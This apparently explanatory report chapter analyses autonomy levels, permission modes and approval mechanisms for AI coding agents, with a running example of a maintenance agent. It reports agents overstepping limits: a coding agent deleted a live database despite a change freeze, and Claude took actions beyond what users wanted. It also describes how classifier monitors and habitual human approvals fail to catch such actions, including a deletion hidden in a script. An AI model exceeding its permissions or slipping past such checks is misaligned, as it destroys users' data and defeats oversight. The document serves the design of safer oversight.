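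### Reversibility that depends on the situation

The same command can be easy to undo one day and impossible to undo another. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each action a reversibility class and uses these classes to calculate a task's "reversibility ratio". The ratio depends on the task's tools, so people can know it before work begins, which is useful for planning. It is less reliable when other people are changing the same files.

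Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having an agent edit a file that someone else then changed. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the two versions kept both changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes for a person to resolve. In their database experiments, removing a table that the agent had created made the database look as it had before, but also removed a row that someone had added since.

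Another experiment contradicted the paper's own label for saving a change in Git, a common system for tracking versions of code. The label was "exactly reversible," but when the agent saved its change in the middle of an unfinished merge, the documented undo command did not fully restore the merge.

These experiments used small artificial files and databases, so they cannot show how often recovery fails at a real company. They do show that having a backup is not enough to make reversibility high. Before relying on a backup of its customer database, the company should restore a copy and check what happens to orders placed since the backup was made. Ghanem requires this kind of evidence for disconnecting a live server from the network. The action may be at L3 if the company has tested automatic restoration, and otherwise at L2.

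An agent's software can also check the situation just before an action. Claude Code's automatic reviewer, for example, looks for unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. In *POLAR*, some actions count as reversible only while a stated limit holds, and their score drops to zero afterwards. An order that can be cancelled within 24 hours would be one such action.

Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite a freeze on changes. The agent could not undo the deletion, but the platform had kept a snapshot that made recovery possible. Whether an action is reversible can therefore depend on who is trying to reverse it and what they can access.

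### Approvals that become automatic

Assigning levels to single actions can produce many approval requests. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of the requested commands are probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. The company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts.

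The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code or customers of their own to lose, so an engineer responsible for the live database might be more careful. Anthropic was also promoting an alternative to manual approval. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, which suggests that W2 offers less protection when a person has already approved dozens of harmless actions.

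People seem to examine plans more closely than individual actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. Plans may be easier to judge because they explain the purpose of the work, although users may also reject them for reasons unrelated to safety.

The levels in the example already reduce the number of requests. The engineer approves the merge and the apology, and does the deletion herself. She can give each decision more attention than if she also had to approve every file the agent reads.

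For more frequent actions, Ghanem recommends setting limits in advance and auditing a sample afterwards. He hypothesizes that this catches more errors than approving each action when an agent takes many of them. Anthropic's experiment supports his prediction that attention declines, but it did not test sampled audits.

An audit sample also has to be large to catch more errors than even an inattentive approver. An auditor who checks 5% of the agent's actions and recognises every error she sees will find about 5% of the errors, roughly the share that the testers caught after 50 prompts. She needs only one-twentieth as many reviews, but she finds the errors after they have happened. The preset limits therefore have to prevent most of the harm, and the audit can show where to tighten them. This arrangement suits edits on a branch, which the engineer can still discard, but not the deletion, because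 an audit cannot bring the records back.

### Classifying each action correctly

A level for an action is useful only if a person or software recognises the action in time. Tool developers can help by labelling their tools. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets them add hints about whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data and whether it reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own five classes and found that the results differed from their draft labels for 118 of 481 tools, about a quarter. For 20 of the 118, the draft labels required approval and the classes based on the hints did not.

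Their labels may also be wrong. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's proposed ratings, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. Some differences arose because the definitions left questions open, such as whether to count every outsider who might notice a change. So even people who write the definitions can find it hard to apply them consistently.

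Fixed rules have the advantage of always giving the same answer. Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks on rules that assign a class according to the details of a request, and all gave the expected result. But the expected results came from the same rules, so the checks only confirm that the software follows the rules. They warn that a database command beginning with "SELECT", which normally reads data, can call a function that does something else. They put any action the system does not recognise in the strictest class.

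A model can use context that a fixed rule misses. Anthropic uses a classifier model to review many of Claude Code's actions in place of a person. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

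In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier did much better than people, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the 52 real cases often depended on what the user had meant. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in an independent test of 128 scenarios with deliberately ambiguous requests, the classifier let through 81% of the risky actions, partly because Claude Code does not send it ordinary edits to project files.

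Stricter classifiers can also block useful work. In a small test in *Parallax* (2026), a security system for agents blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration and 18 in its strictest. A classifier trained on malicious text rather than agent actions caused 14 of these errors by mistaking ordinary actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, for attacks.

These error rates come from different sets of actions, so they do not establish which system is best. But they suggest that the maintenance agent's company should not rely on a classifier alone to protect its customer records. Without write access to the live database, the agent cannot delete the records, even if it hides the command in a script or the classifier labels the deletion as approved by the engineer.

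## Separate levels for the stages of a task

Even a single action involves several kinds of work. Before the maintenance agent can merge a change to the login code (d), it has to collect error reports, work out what went wrong and choose a fix. A person might take part in only some of these stages, and a single level for the merge cannot show which ones.

### Four stages, four levels

Engineers and psychologists faced this problem with cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automated work into four stages and gives each its own level. A system therefore has an autonomy profile, which is a set of levels instead of a single one.

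| Stage | What happens | Level in a missile-defence system |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The system collects and filters data | High |
| Information analysis | It combines the data into an assessment | High |
| Decision selection | It chooses a response | High |
| Action implementation | It carries out the response | Low |

The last column shows one of the paper's own examples, the THAAD system for intercepting ballistic missiles. The system does most of the work up to the choice of a response, but a person controls whether the response is carried out. An average of the four levels would be fairly high and would hide this human control, which is the most important fact about the system.

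The levels are largely independent of each other. A hospital could let software diagnose a patient and a doctor choose the treatment, or the reverse.

For decisions and actions, Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-level scale:

- Level 1: the computer gives no help.
- Levels 2 to 4: it offers every option, then a few, then only one.
- Level 5: it carries out its suggestion if a person approves.
- Level 6: it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time.
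- Levels 7 to 10: it acts by itself. It always informs the person afterwards at Level 7, only when she asks at Level 8, and only if it chooses to at Level 9. At Level 10 it ignores her.

On the working scale, W1 covers Levels 2 to 4, and W2 matches Level 5. Level 6 has no exact counterpart, because a person's silence counts as consent at that level.

The first two stages need other descriptions, since there may be nothing to approve when a system only displays data. At a moderate level of acquisition, the system might highlight the important items and leave the rest visible. At a high level, it filters the data so that the person sees only what the system selected, as when an agent reduces 400 error reports to one paragraph.

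### Choosing a level for each stage

A designer who follows the model picks provisional levels and first checks how they affect the people involved. Parasuraman and colleagues consider four effects:

- mental workload, which automation can reduce, or increase if the system itself is hard to monitor;
- situation awareness, meaning how well the person understands what is going on;
- complacency, where she stops checking a system that is usually right;
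- loss of skill, for example when an engineer who has not diagnosed a login fault for a year can no longer judge the agent's diagnosis.

The designer then considers reliability, the cost of errors and how easily the parts of the system fit together. Risk here is the probability of an error multiplied by its cost. Suppose one merge in 200 is faulty, and a faulty merge costs the company $20,000. The expected cost is $100 per merge. A $40 review that catches half the faults saves $50 on average, which is $10 more than it costs. If the engineer is tired and catches only 5%, the same review saves $5, which is less than it costs.

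The paper applies these criteria to air traffic control. It recommends high automation for collecting and analysing information, provided the system is reliable. In risky situations, such as when two aircraft are getting too close, the computer should at most suggest a solution to the controller. The same system could choose by itself when the risk is low, so even a profile may need to change with the situation.

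### When the automation fails

The model is useful for safety only if it matters which stages a company automates. A 2014 meta-analysis tested this by combining 18 experiments on simulated work such as process control and aviation, most of them with students. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it had a higher level within a stage, or if it also automated a later stage.

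Few of the experiments reported standard effect sizes, so the researchers compared rankings. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated Kendall's τ. Without ties, this is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ ranges from 1, when the two rankings agree completely, to −1, when they are reversed. For example, if an experiment compares three systems and the rankings agree on the order of two of the three pairs, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

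| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to help while it worked but to leave people worse at taking over when it failed. The evidence for the benefit is strong (p < 0.001). The evidence for the harm during breakdowns is weaker (p = 0.03), and the result for situation awareness only just reaches the usual significance threshold.

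The researchers then looked at six experiments in which the automation went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose an action. The average τ rose to 0.68 for normal operation and fell to −0.90 after a breakdown. They concluded that people recover much better if they still take part in choosing what to do.

Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears. Also, τ measures how consistently performance declined, not how much, so a small but regular decline can produce the same value as a severe one. The evidence gives some support for treating the choice of an action as a boundary, but it does not show how much harm a company would avoid by leaving that choice to a person.

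Specialists also disagree about how well such results apply outside the laboratory. Kaber, whose experiments are among the 18, questioned how useful the model is for designers. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism and wanted research to move from constrained, artificial situations to real operating environments. They suspected that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators of complex systems do. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could address some of Kaber's concerns.

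The experiments also tested one kind of failure, in which the automation stopped and a person had to do its work. The maintenance agent might fail this way during an outage, but it might also keep working and confidently propose the wrong fix. The engineer would then have to notice the mistake before she could recover from it.

### The merge as a profile

Suppose the maintenance agent collects and analyses the evidence alone, proposes the merge for the engineer to decide on, and carries it out after she approves. Its profile for (d) is (W4, W4, W1, W2).

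| Stage | Level | What the engineer needs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | W4 | Which reports the agent read, and which it left out |
| Analysis | W4 | Whether the evidence supports the agent's diagnosis |
| Decision | W1 | Whether to merge this fix, try another or restore the previous version |
| Implementation | W2 | Whether the change she approves is the one the agent will merge |

"W2" describes only the last row. It shows the engineer that the agent will wait for her, but it doesn't show that nobody else has checked the diagnosis. If she looks only at the changed lines of code, she may approve a well-written fix for the wrong fault.

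The same label would apply if the engineer found the fault herself, decided which line to change and had the agent merge the correction once she approved it. That profile is (W0, W0, W0, W2). She would already know why the change was necessary, so she could reasonably approve it in a few seconds, which is not enough time in the first arrangement.

The profile also has weaknesses. When the agent proposes a merge, it is already helping with the decision, which crosses the boundary that the meta-analysis identified. To avoid this, it would have to present only the diagnosis and test results and leave the engineer to think of a response. This would take longer, and a company that bought the agent to repair software might not accept it.

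The last two stages can also merge. If the agent displays its proposal above an "Approve" button, the engineer decides and authorises with the same click. The profile still lists a W1 and a W2, but she may never have considered the alternatives. Ghanem requires an approver to form her own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, which would keep the stages separate.

### Where agents do not fit the stages

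A stage can contain all four stages on a smaller scale. To collect evidence for the merge, the agent looks at the list of reports, judges which are relevant, chooses one and opens it. If it does this 200 times, a complete record would contain 800 levels, most of them for trivial steps. The profile of (d) is readable because it treats all that work as one stage, and the company has to decide how much work to count as one stage.

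The repetition can also make a final approval less effective. If the agent misreads one report early on, the mistake can influence which reports it opens next, which explanation it prefers and which tests it runs. One approval at the end is much less work for the engineer than 200 along the way, but by then the agent has chosen what she will see, and most of the evidence may support the same mistake.

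Collecting information, the acquisition stage, can also have effects of its own. To reproduce the fault, the agent might try to log in as a real customer and lock the account after too many failed attempts. A large search of the live database could slow the service for everyone. The simplest solution is to treat any information-gathering that can change or disclose something as an action when assigning its level. The W4 in the profile would then cover only harmless reading.

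Separate levels can also be hard to check, because the stages may leave no separate records. In a single response, a model can interpret a report, settle on a cause and produce the command that changes the code. The permission system checks only the command. An auditor can compare the levels for acquisition and implementation with the agent's tool permissions, but may find no setting for analysis or decision.

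The company can create the missing boundary by making the agent submit its diagnosis and wait before choosing a fix, much as Claude Code waits in Plan Mode. Without that pause, the middle two entries describe how the company hopes people will work with the agent, and an outsider cannot easily verify them.

### Profiles on other dimensions

A profile need not consist of stages. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions:

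- autonomy, from A.0 (the system depends entirely on the person or organisation directing it) to A.5 (it performs all tasks without oversight);
- efficacy, from E.0 to E.5, meaning how far the agent can affect its environment and how much that environment matters to people;
- goal complexity, from GC.0 (no goal) to GC.5 (the agent can generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague ones);
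- generality, meaning how wide a range of work the agent can do.

The dimensions are most useful in combination. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained and other conditions are met. The maintenance agent's effects are almost wholly contained when it runs isolated tests, but not when it works on the live database.

Efficacy is itself a combination of two scales. An agent that can only observe is at E.0. Otherwise, its level depends on its impact (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) and its environment (simulated, mediated by people, or physical). If each is numbered from 1 to 3, the published matrix amounts to

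E = impact + environment − 1.

An agent with constrained impact in a physical environment is therefore at E.3, and so is one with comprehensive control over a simulation. A robot that can nudge a few objects probably needs different safeguards from a program that controls an entire virtual world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a rough guide and expect its weights to vary by use.

The live database does not fit any of the three environments. It is not a simulation, because real customers lose their data. It is not mediated, because the agent's command deletes the data without any person carrying it out, and it is not physical, because that definition refers to tangible objects. A company would probably have to choose the closest category, and two companies might choose differently.

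Lassiter and Bent organise their survey around another list: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence (whether a system stays consistent in its memory, context and intent). Both lists include autonomy and goals, but theirs adds learning and omits generality, so profiles from the two schemes cannot be compared entry by entry.

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how developers build agent platforms. Its name stands for six axes: architecture, security, tool integration, execution, level of autonomy and deployment. It adapts its five autonomy levels from Interface's. At L1 every action needs an instruction, at L2 a person approves each action, at L3 the agent works within a predefined scope, at L4 it carries out complex goals from beginning to end, and at L5 it operates continuously without oversight. The paper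 classifies eight platforms on all six axes, and their positions on three of the axes appear here.

| Platform | Autonomy | Security | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | L2 by design, L4 in much actual use | S2 | The user's device |
| Hermes | L3 or L4 | S3 | A server the user manages |
| AutoGPT | L4 | S2 | A server the user manages |
| CrewAI | L3 | S3 | Inside the user's own application |
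| LangGraph | L2 to L3 | S3 | The vendor's cloud or the user's application |
| n8n | L3 | S4 | The user's server or the vendor's cloud |
| Dify | L3 | S4 | The user's server or the vendor's cloud |
| AutoGen / Microsoft Agent Framework | L3 to L4 | S3 | Inside the user's own application |

At S2, security relies on patches, approval prompts and lists of permitted actions. S3 adds built-in access controls and isolation, and S4 adds features that large organisations expect, such as audit logs and permissions for each job role.

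CrewAI, n8n and Dify all have autonomy level L3, so a buyer who saw only the level would miss that CrewAI has weaker built-in security than the other two. Li and colleagues report that all eight platforms have distinct profiles, but n8n and Dify differ on only one axis, tool integration. Dify relies on the Model Context Protocol, while n8n relies on a large library of ready-made connectors, so distinct profiles do not necessarily mean that people have different roles.

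The most revealing entry is for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can instruct through apps such as WhatsApp. It is designed to require approval for each action, but many users select "allow always", which in practice moves it to L4. The five additional axes don't resolve this discrepancy, because Li and colleagues classify the platform by its main or typical configuration.

The eight platforms are also a small sample. None combines local operation with S4 security. Li and colleagues call this a gap in the market but acknowledge that it could reflect either a fundamental constraint or current design choices.

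### Comparing profiles

A single level always ranks agents by autonomy, even if the ranking means little. With a separate level for each of four stages, one agent is clearly more autonomous than another only if its level is at least as high in every stage and higher in at least one, so two agents often can't be ranked.

The merge's profile, (W4, W4, W1, W2), ranks below (W4, W4, W4, W4). But an agent that only advises on the evidence and the diagnosis, then chooses and carries out the fix alone, has the profile (W1, W1, W4, W4), which ranks neither above nor below the merge's. Five levels and four stages give 5⁴ = 625 possible profiles, and only about 26% of pairs of different profiles can be ranked.

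The meta-analysis had the same limitation. None of its experiments compared high automation of an early stage with low automation of a later one, and the researchers saw no sound way to rank such a pair. They would have needed to know how many levels of decision-making automation equal one level of analysis automation, which nobody has measured. The categories on some ASTELD axes can't be ranked even in principle. For example, a platform built as one long-running process is neither higher nor lower than one built as a visual workflow.

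This hardly matters to an engineer about to approve a merge, because she needs to know which parts of the work nobody has checked, and she can see that from the separate levels for each stage. A buyer who wants to compare 30 products has more reason to object.

### A profile of what?

A profile is more detailed than a single level, but it does not determine what is being classified. The four stages can describe anything from one action to a whole control room. ASTELD's profiles describe platforms. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile systems such as ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 with tools, and note that the same model's profile can vary greatly with its tools and environment, so their unit is closer to a deployment than to a model.

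Choosing too large a unit causes the same trouble as before. Under the rules already set for the maintenance agent, three of its actions have these profiles:

| Action | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c) Run isolated tests | W4 | W4 | W4 | W4 |
| (d) Merge login code | W4 | W4 | W1 | W2 |
| (f) Delete customer records | W4 | W4 | W1 | W0 |

One profile for the whole agent could accurately report W4 for the first two stages, at least for these actions. But no single entry would be accurate for implementation, where the levels are W4, W2 and W0. The company could give each action its own profile, but each action would then need four entries instead of one. Or it could keep a single level for the tests, whose stages all have the same level, and use profiles only for the merge and the deletion, where an engineer has to know which part of the work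 she must do.

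## When the level changes during a session

The engineer may get no signal when the maintenance agent moves from reading reports to editing code to deleting customer records, whereas a driver switches each feature on or off herself.

A level switch is a change during a session in the autonomy level that applies to the agent's next action. Four kinds of event can trigger a switch.

| Trigger | What someone or something must detect | Who decides | What the user sees | How it fails |
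|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user changes mode | A keystroke or menu choice | The user | A new label on the screen | She picks the wrong mode or forgets which one is on |
| A new task begins | A change of goal | The user, or an agent that plans its own work | Often nothing | The agent treats the new work as part of the old task |
| The agent proposes another class of action | A command or target that matches a rule, or a classifier's warning | The author of the rule, then whoever answers the prompt | A request for approval | The software misclassifies the action, or the user approves out of habit |
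| The agent asks for help | The agent's own uncertainty | The agent | A question | The agent doesn't ask, or nobody answers |

### How each trigger works

A change of mode is the easiest trigger to detect. Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes a keyboard shortcut that switches a running session to the next mode. If the user switches while a classifier is still checking an action, Claude Code discards the verdict if the new mode would not have used the classifier for that action, and normally asks the user to decide instead. An administrator can also force a switch by disabling automatic mode for an organisation, which removes it from sessions already in progress.

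The switch may still come too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures, uses the term "intervention or handoff failure" for an attempted stop or transfer that does not restore human control. If the engineer returns to manual approval after the agent has deleted the records, the switch does not bring them back.

New tasks are much harder to detect. The clearest marker in Claude Code is the approval of a plan, which ends the planning mode and starts the mode that the user selects for the work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start, but leaves it to future research to test whether this improves decisions. Such a confirmation would mark the start of the login repair, but not the start of the clean-up of duplicate records if the agent added that later.

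To detect a new class of action, the software compares each proposed action with a set of rules. In OpenAI's Codex, these rules depend partly on location. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the "Auto" preset lets the agent edit files and run commands in the working folder, but the agent must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Software can detect fairly reliably when an action crosses that boundary, but some important changes never cross it. For example, deleting the only copy of a file inside the folder may be worse than saving a harmless note outside it.

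Prompting users also does not guarantee that they will think carefully before deciding. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) bases this point on earlier research on permission requests and security warnings, in which users did not always understand a request or assess its consequences.

The last trigger depends on the agent recognising that it needs help, and some products discourage or prevent it from asking. Claude Code's automatic mode encourages Claude to keep working without clarifying questions, and its "don't ask" mode blocks the tool for asking them. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes an "Autopilot" mode for agents in the code editor Visual Studio Code. This mode automatically answers questions that would otherwise hold up the work, so the agent may ask for help and receive an answer that no person gave.

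Claude Code can also involve the user when the agent does not ask for help. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts asking the user for approval. Approving the next action restores automatic mode. If a command in automatic mode would delete a critical location, such as the user's home folder, the terminal shows a prompt and refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. At Level 6 of Parasuraman and colleagues' scale, by contrast, the system goes ahead unless the user objects in time. Refusal is a better default for a deletion, since the user can run the command later but may be unable to recover the files.

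### Modes that cover a whole session

Current coding agents let a user set one mode for a session and change it at any time. Claude Code's main modes are based on different units of classification.

| Mode | What goes ahead without a prompt | Nearest level | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reading and exploring, while edits wait for approval of the plan | W1 for edits | The task |
| Manual | Mostly reading | W2 | The action |
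| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands in the working folder | W3 for these, W2 for most others | A class of actions in one place |
| Auto | Actions that the rules or a classifier allow | W3 | The action for the software, the session for the user |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | W4, or W3 if someone supervises | The deployment |

In plan mode, one decision can cover a whole repair. Manual mode relies on the user being able to judge each action separately. "Accept edits" is the closest to a driving automation feature, because it combines a division of roles with a domain, the working folder. In automatic mode, the classifier checks individual actions, but the user may have made only one decision, at the start of the session or earlier.

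Bypass mode makes sense only for some deployments. Anthropic recommends it for isolated environments without internet access, where the agent cannot damage the user's system. It would be reasonable for the maintenance agent's isolated tests but reckless in an installation connected to the live database.

Microsoft attaches its permission level to the chat session as well. Copilot, the agent built into the editor, has three levels:

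- "Manual permissions" uses the user's approval settings and asks about everything they do not cover.
- "Assisted permissions" has a model assess each action and asks the user about those it does not approve.
- "Allow all" runs every tool without confirmation.

Copilot sessions start at the manual level unless someone has changed the default. Current versions of Claude Code start most interactive sessions in automatic mode. OpenAI recommends the "Auto" preset for folders under version control and a read-only mode for others. A developer who uses all three products may therefore have a different role in each before she changes any settings.

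No mode fully determines the level, because rules for particular tools and actions also apply. Even in bypass mode, the user gets a prompt when an explicit rule requires approval. A session's mode is better understood as a baseline with exceptions. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a coding agent with adjustable autonomy, reports survey evidence that developers want such exceptions. The same programmer may want strict oversight of some files or actions and much lighter oversight of others.

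### How people use the modes

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on sessions. It draws on complete Claude Code sessions and on separate tool uses by other companies' software. For Claude Code, it measures time by turn. A turn begins when Claude starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| Measure | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
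|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, before 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. That would explain why both figures rise. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And at the time, new users had to turn on automatic approval themselves, so some of the increase in automatic approval may have come simply from people discovering the setting.

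The experienced users are also unusual. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before publication had averaged about five a day. Users who disliked the agent had probably left long before that point. The figures therefore don't show that a typical new user would grant the same autonomy after enough practice.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that more capable models were not the only cause.

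Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval or confirmation before an action in 11%. When people interrupted, they supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases and changed the requirements in 5%. Many stops therefore changed the content of the work without changing what the agent was allowed to do.

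### What a session can hide

These figures support the session as a unit for describing how people use an agent. The same product ran with full automatic approval in some sessions and not in others, so one level for the product would have missed that difference. Software can also record a session's mode without determining where a task begins.

The figures are much less informative about the autonomy of the work inside a session. A fully auto-approved session might contain only file searches, or it might end by deleting customer records. A session outside that category could still have run 99 of its 100 actions without approval. Turn length has a similar limitation, since a 45-minute turn may consist entirely of harmless tests and an irreversible deletion takes a second.

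The choice of denominator also affects the comparison, because Anthropic counted automatic approval by session but interruptions by turn. If a session had four turns and interruptions were independent, rates of 5% and 9% per turn would mean that about 19% and 31% of sessions had at least one interruption. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This doesn't contradict the higher interruption rate among experienced users, because the two figures cover different people and use different units.

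Data on individual actions also give only a partial view. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool uses by other companies' software and estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way and 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic could not group the actions by session, so the sample cannot show whether an irreversible action followed careful supervision or an hour without any.

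### Later data

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, so a session could easily have about 40 actions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude averaged about eight actions per turn when the user made most of the execution decisions, and 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

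For this study, Anthropic assigned each session to one of nine kinds of work, such as fixing code, operating software or writing documents. The maintenance agent in the example does all three, but its session would probably count only as "fixing". The label is useful for tracking people's main uses of the agent, but it would leave out the apology and the deletion.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also reports long turns, using Claude Code records from companies whose software work Jellyfish tracks. In late April 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn with Opus 4.7 lasted about 90 minutes. These turns include idle time, and one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated checks. The 90-minute figure therefore does not directly continue Anthropic's series or show that an agent made independent decisions for 90 minutes.

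Anthropic reported in August, along with the high approval rate for prompts, that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. That month, it also began making automatic mode the default. A future rise in automatically approved sessions would be weaker evidence of trust than the earlier figures, because many users would just have kept the default.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person acts as if a system were in one mode while it is in another. It is a familiar problem in aircraft cockpits. On some airliners, the same control sets either an angle or a rate of descent, depending on the mode. A pilot who has lost track of the mode can enter a sensible angle and have the aircraft treat it as a dangerously fast rate of descent.

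*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) defines a mode as a state in which a system has given behaviours, goals and priorities. To understand the current mode, a person needs to know how the system behaves in it and what would make it change. The guidelines therefore recommend a clear notice of each change and an indicator that always shows the current mode. Frequent switching makes the mode harder to understand because the person has to keep revising her understanding of her own role, often while concentrating on something else.

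Claude Code has a permanent indicator in its status bar, and the interface still leaves room for confusion:

- The shortcut that changes modes has another effect when a plan is awaiting approval. It approves the plan.
- "Accept edits" also allows commands that delete files in the working folder, which a user might not expect from the name.
- If a user has made bypass mode available in an interactive terminal session, Claude Code does not enforce the restrictions of plan mode. Claude still has instructions not to edit anything, but an attempted edit would go ahead without a prompt.

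In the last case, a user could read the status bar correctly and still be wrong about which actions the software will stop. Similar mode names can also mislead her when she switches products. In Codex's "Auto" preset, a person approves actions outside the working folder by default. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, a classifier normally makes those decisions. Autopilot in Visual Studio Code approves every tool call.

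More notices might not solve the problem. If the status bar flashed whenever the agent moved between reading and editing, the engineer might soon ignore it, even when the agent reached the live database.

### Counting the switches

The levels already worked out for the six actions are W4 for reading (a), W3 for editing (b), W4 for testing (c), W2 for the merge (d), W2 for the apology (e) and W1 for the deletion (f). If every action carries its own level, the level changes four times from (a) to (f), staying the same only between the merge and the apology.

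A repair rarely succeeds on the first attempt. Suppose the agent edits and tests the code n times before the tests pass. Each extra round adds two switches, so the total is

switches = 2n + 2.

The company could instead keep the session at W3 and stop only for the merge, the apology and the deletion. The level would then change from W3 to W2 before the merge and from W2 to W1 before the deletion.

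| Rounds of editing and testing | Switches with a level for every action | Switches with a W3 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 2 |
| 20 | 42 | 2 |

Both arrangements require the engineer to act at the same three points. The extra switches only let her stop supervising during each test and require her to resume during each edit, which is impractical if a test takes 30 seconds. The W3 baseline is slightly too strict for reading and testing, but it never gives the agent more autonomy than the individual levels allow.

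If the software returned to W3 after every approval, it would switch levels five times by the time the agent reached the deletion. That is still few switches, and each would coincide with a decision the engineer has to make or has just made. The company can show the baseline level at all times and use prominent notices only for the exceptions.

This arrangement fails if the software does not recognise an exception. For example, a deletion hidden in a script might then go ahead at W3.

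### When a raised level should end

Suppose customers have been locked out for an hour, and the engineer raises merges from W2 to W3 so that the agent can release fixes to the login code without waiting for her. That is a reasonable decision during the emergency, but if W3 remains in force for all merges, the agent might merge a fix to the payment code the following week without review.

Microsoft lets users of Copilot approve a command once, for the current session, or always, which persists after a restart. None of these options corresponds to a task. If the task is a repair, approving one command may not cover all of it, while approving the command for the session may also cover unrelated work that follows. The repair could also continue in a second session, which the session approval would not cover.

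The level was raised for the task, so it makes sense to lower it when the task ends, provided that someone can tell when that is. The company could end the permission when the repair passes its completion test, or at the close of the session if it has not passed by then. The agent should not decide whether the task is still going on, because it would then control how long its own permission lasts.

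Anthropic treats permissions and restrictions differently when users state them in conversation. In automatic mode, an approval normally covers one destructive action unless the user makes clear that it is a standing approval. The user also has to name the specific danger, such as overwriting the history of a particular branch. A restriction such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, even if Claude judges that a condition for lifting it has been met.

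That difference is sensible, because the engineer just has to answer another question if a permission ends too early, whereas the agent may do something she ruled out if a restriction does. But the classifier finds these restrictions by rereading the conversation before each check, since Claude Code does not store them as rules. A restriction can therefore be lost when the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message containing it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

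Ending permissions early produces more prompts, which is the main argument against it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* hypothesizes that developers review requests less closely as more of them arrive in a session, and the decline in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is consistent with this. Low-risk permissions, such as running the isolated tests, can therefore last for months, but permission to merge into the login code should end when the repair is done.

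*Hedwig* uses a developer's past interactions with the agent to decide when to involve her. Developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for some time, so this could spare them a lot of configuration. But the level may also rise gradually without anyone choosing to raise it. The software should ask the developer to confirm a learned change before applying it to actions such as merges or emails.

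### Recording the level in force

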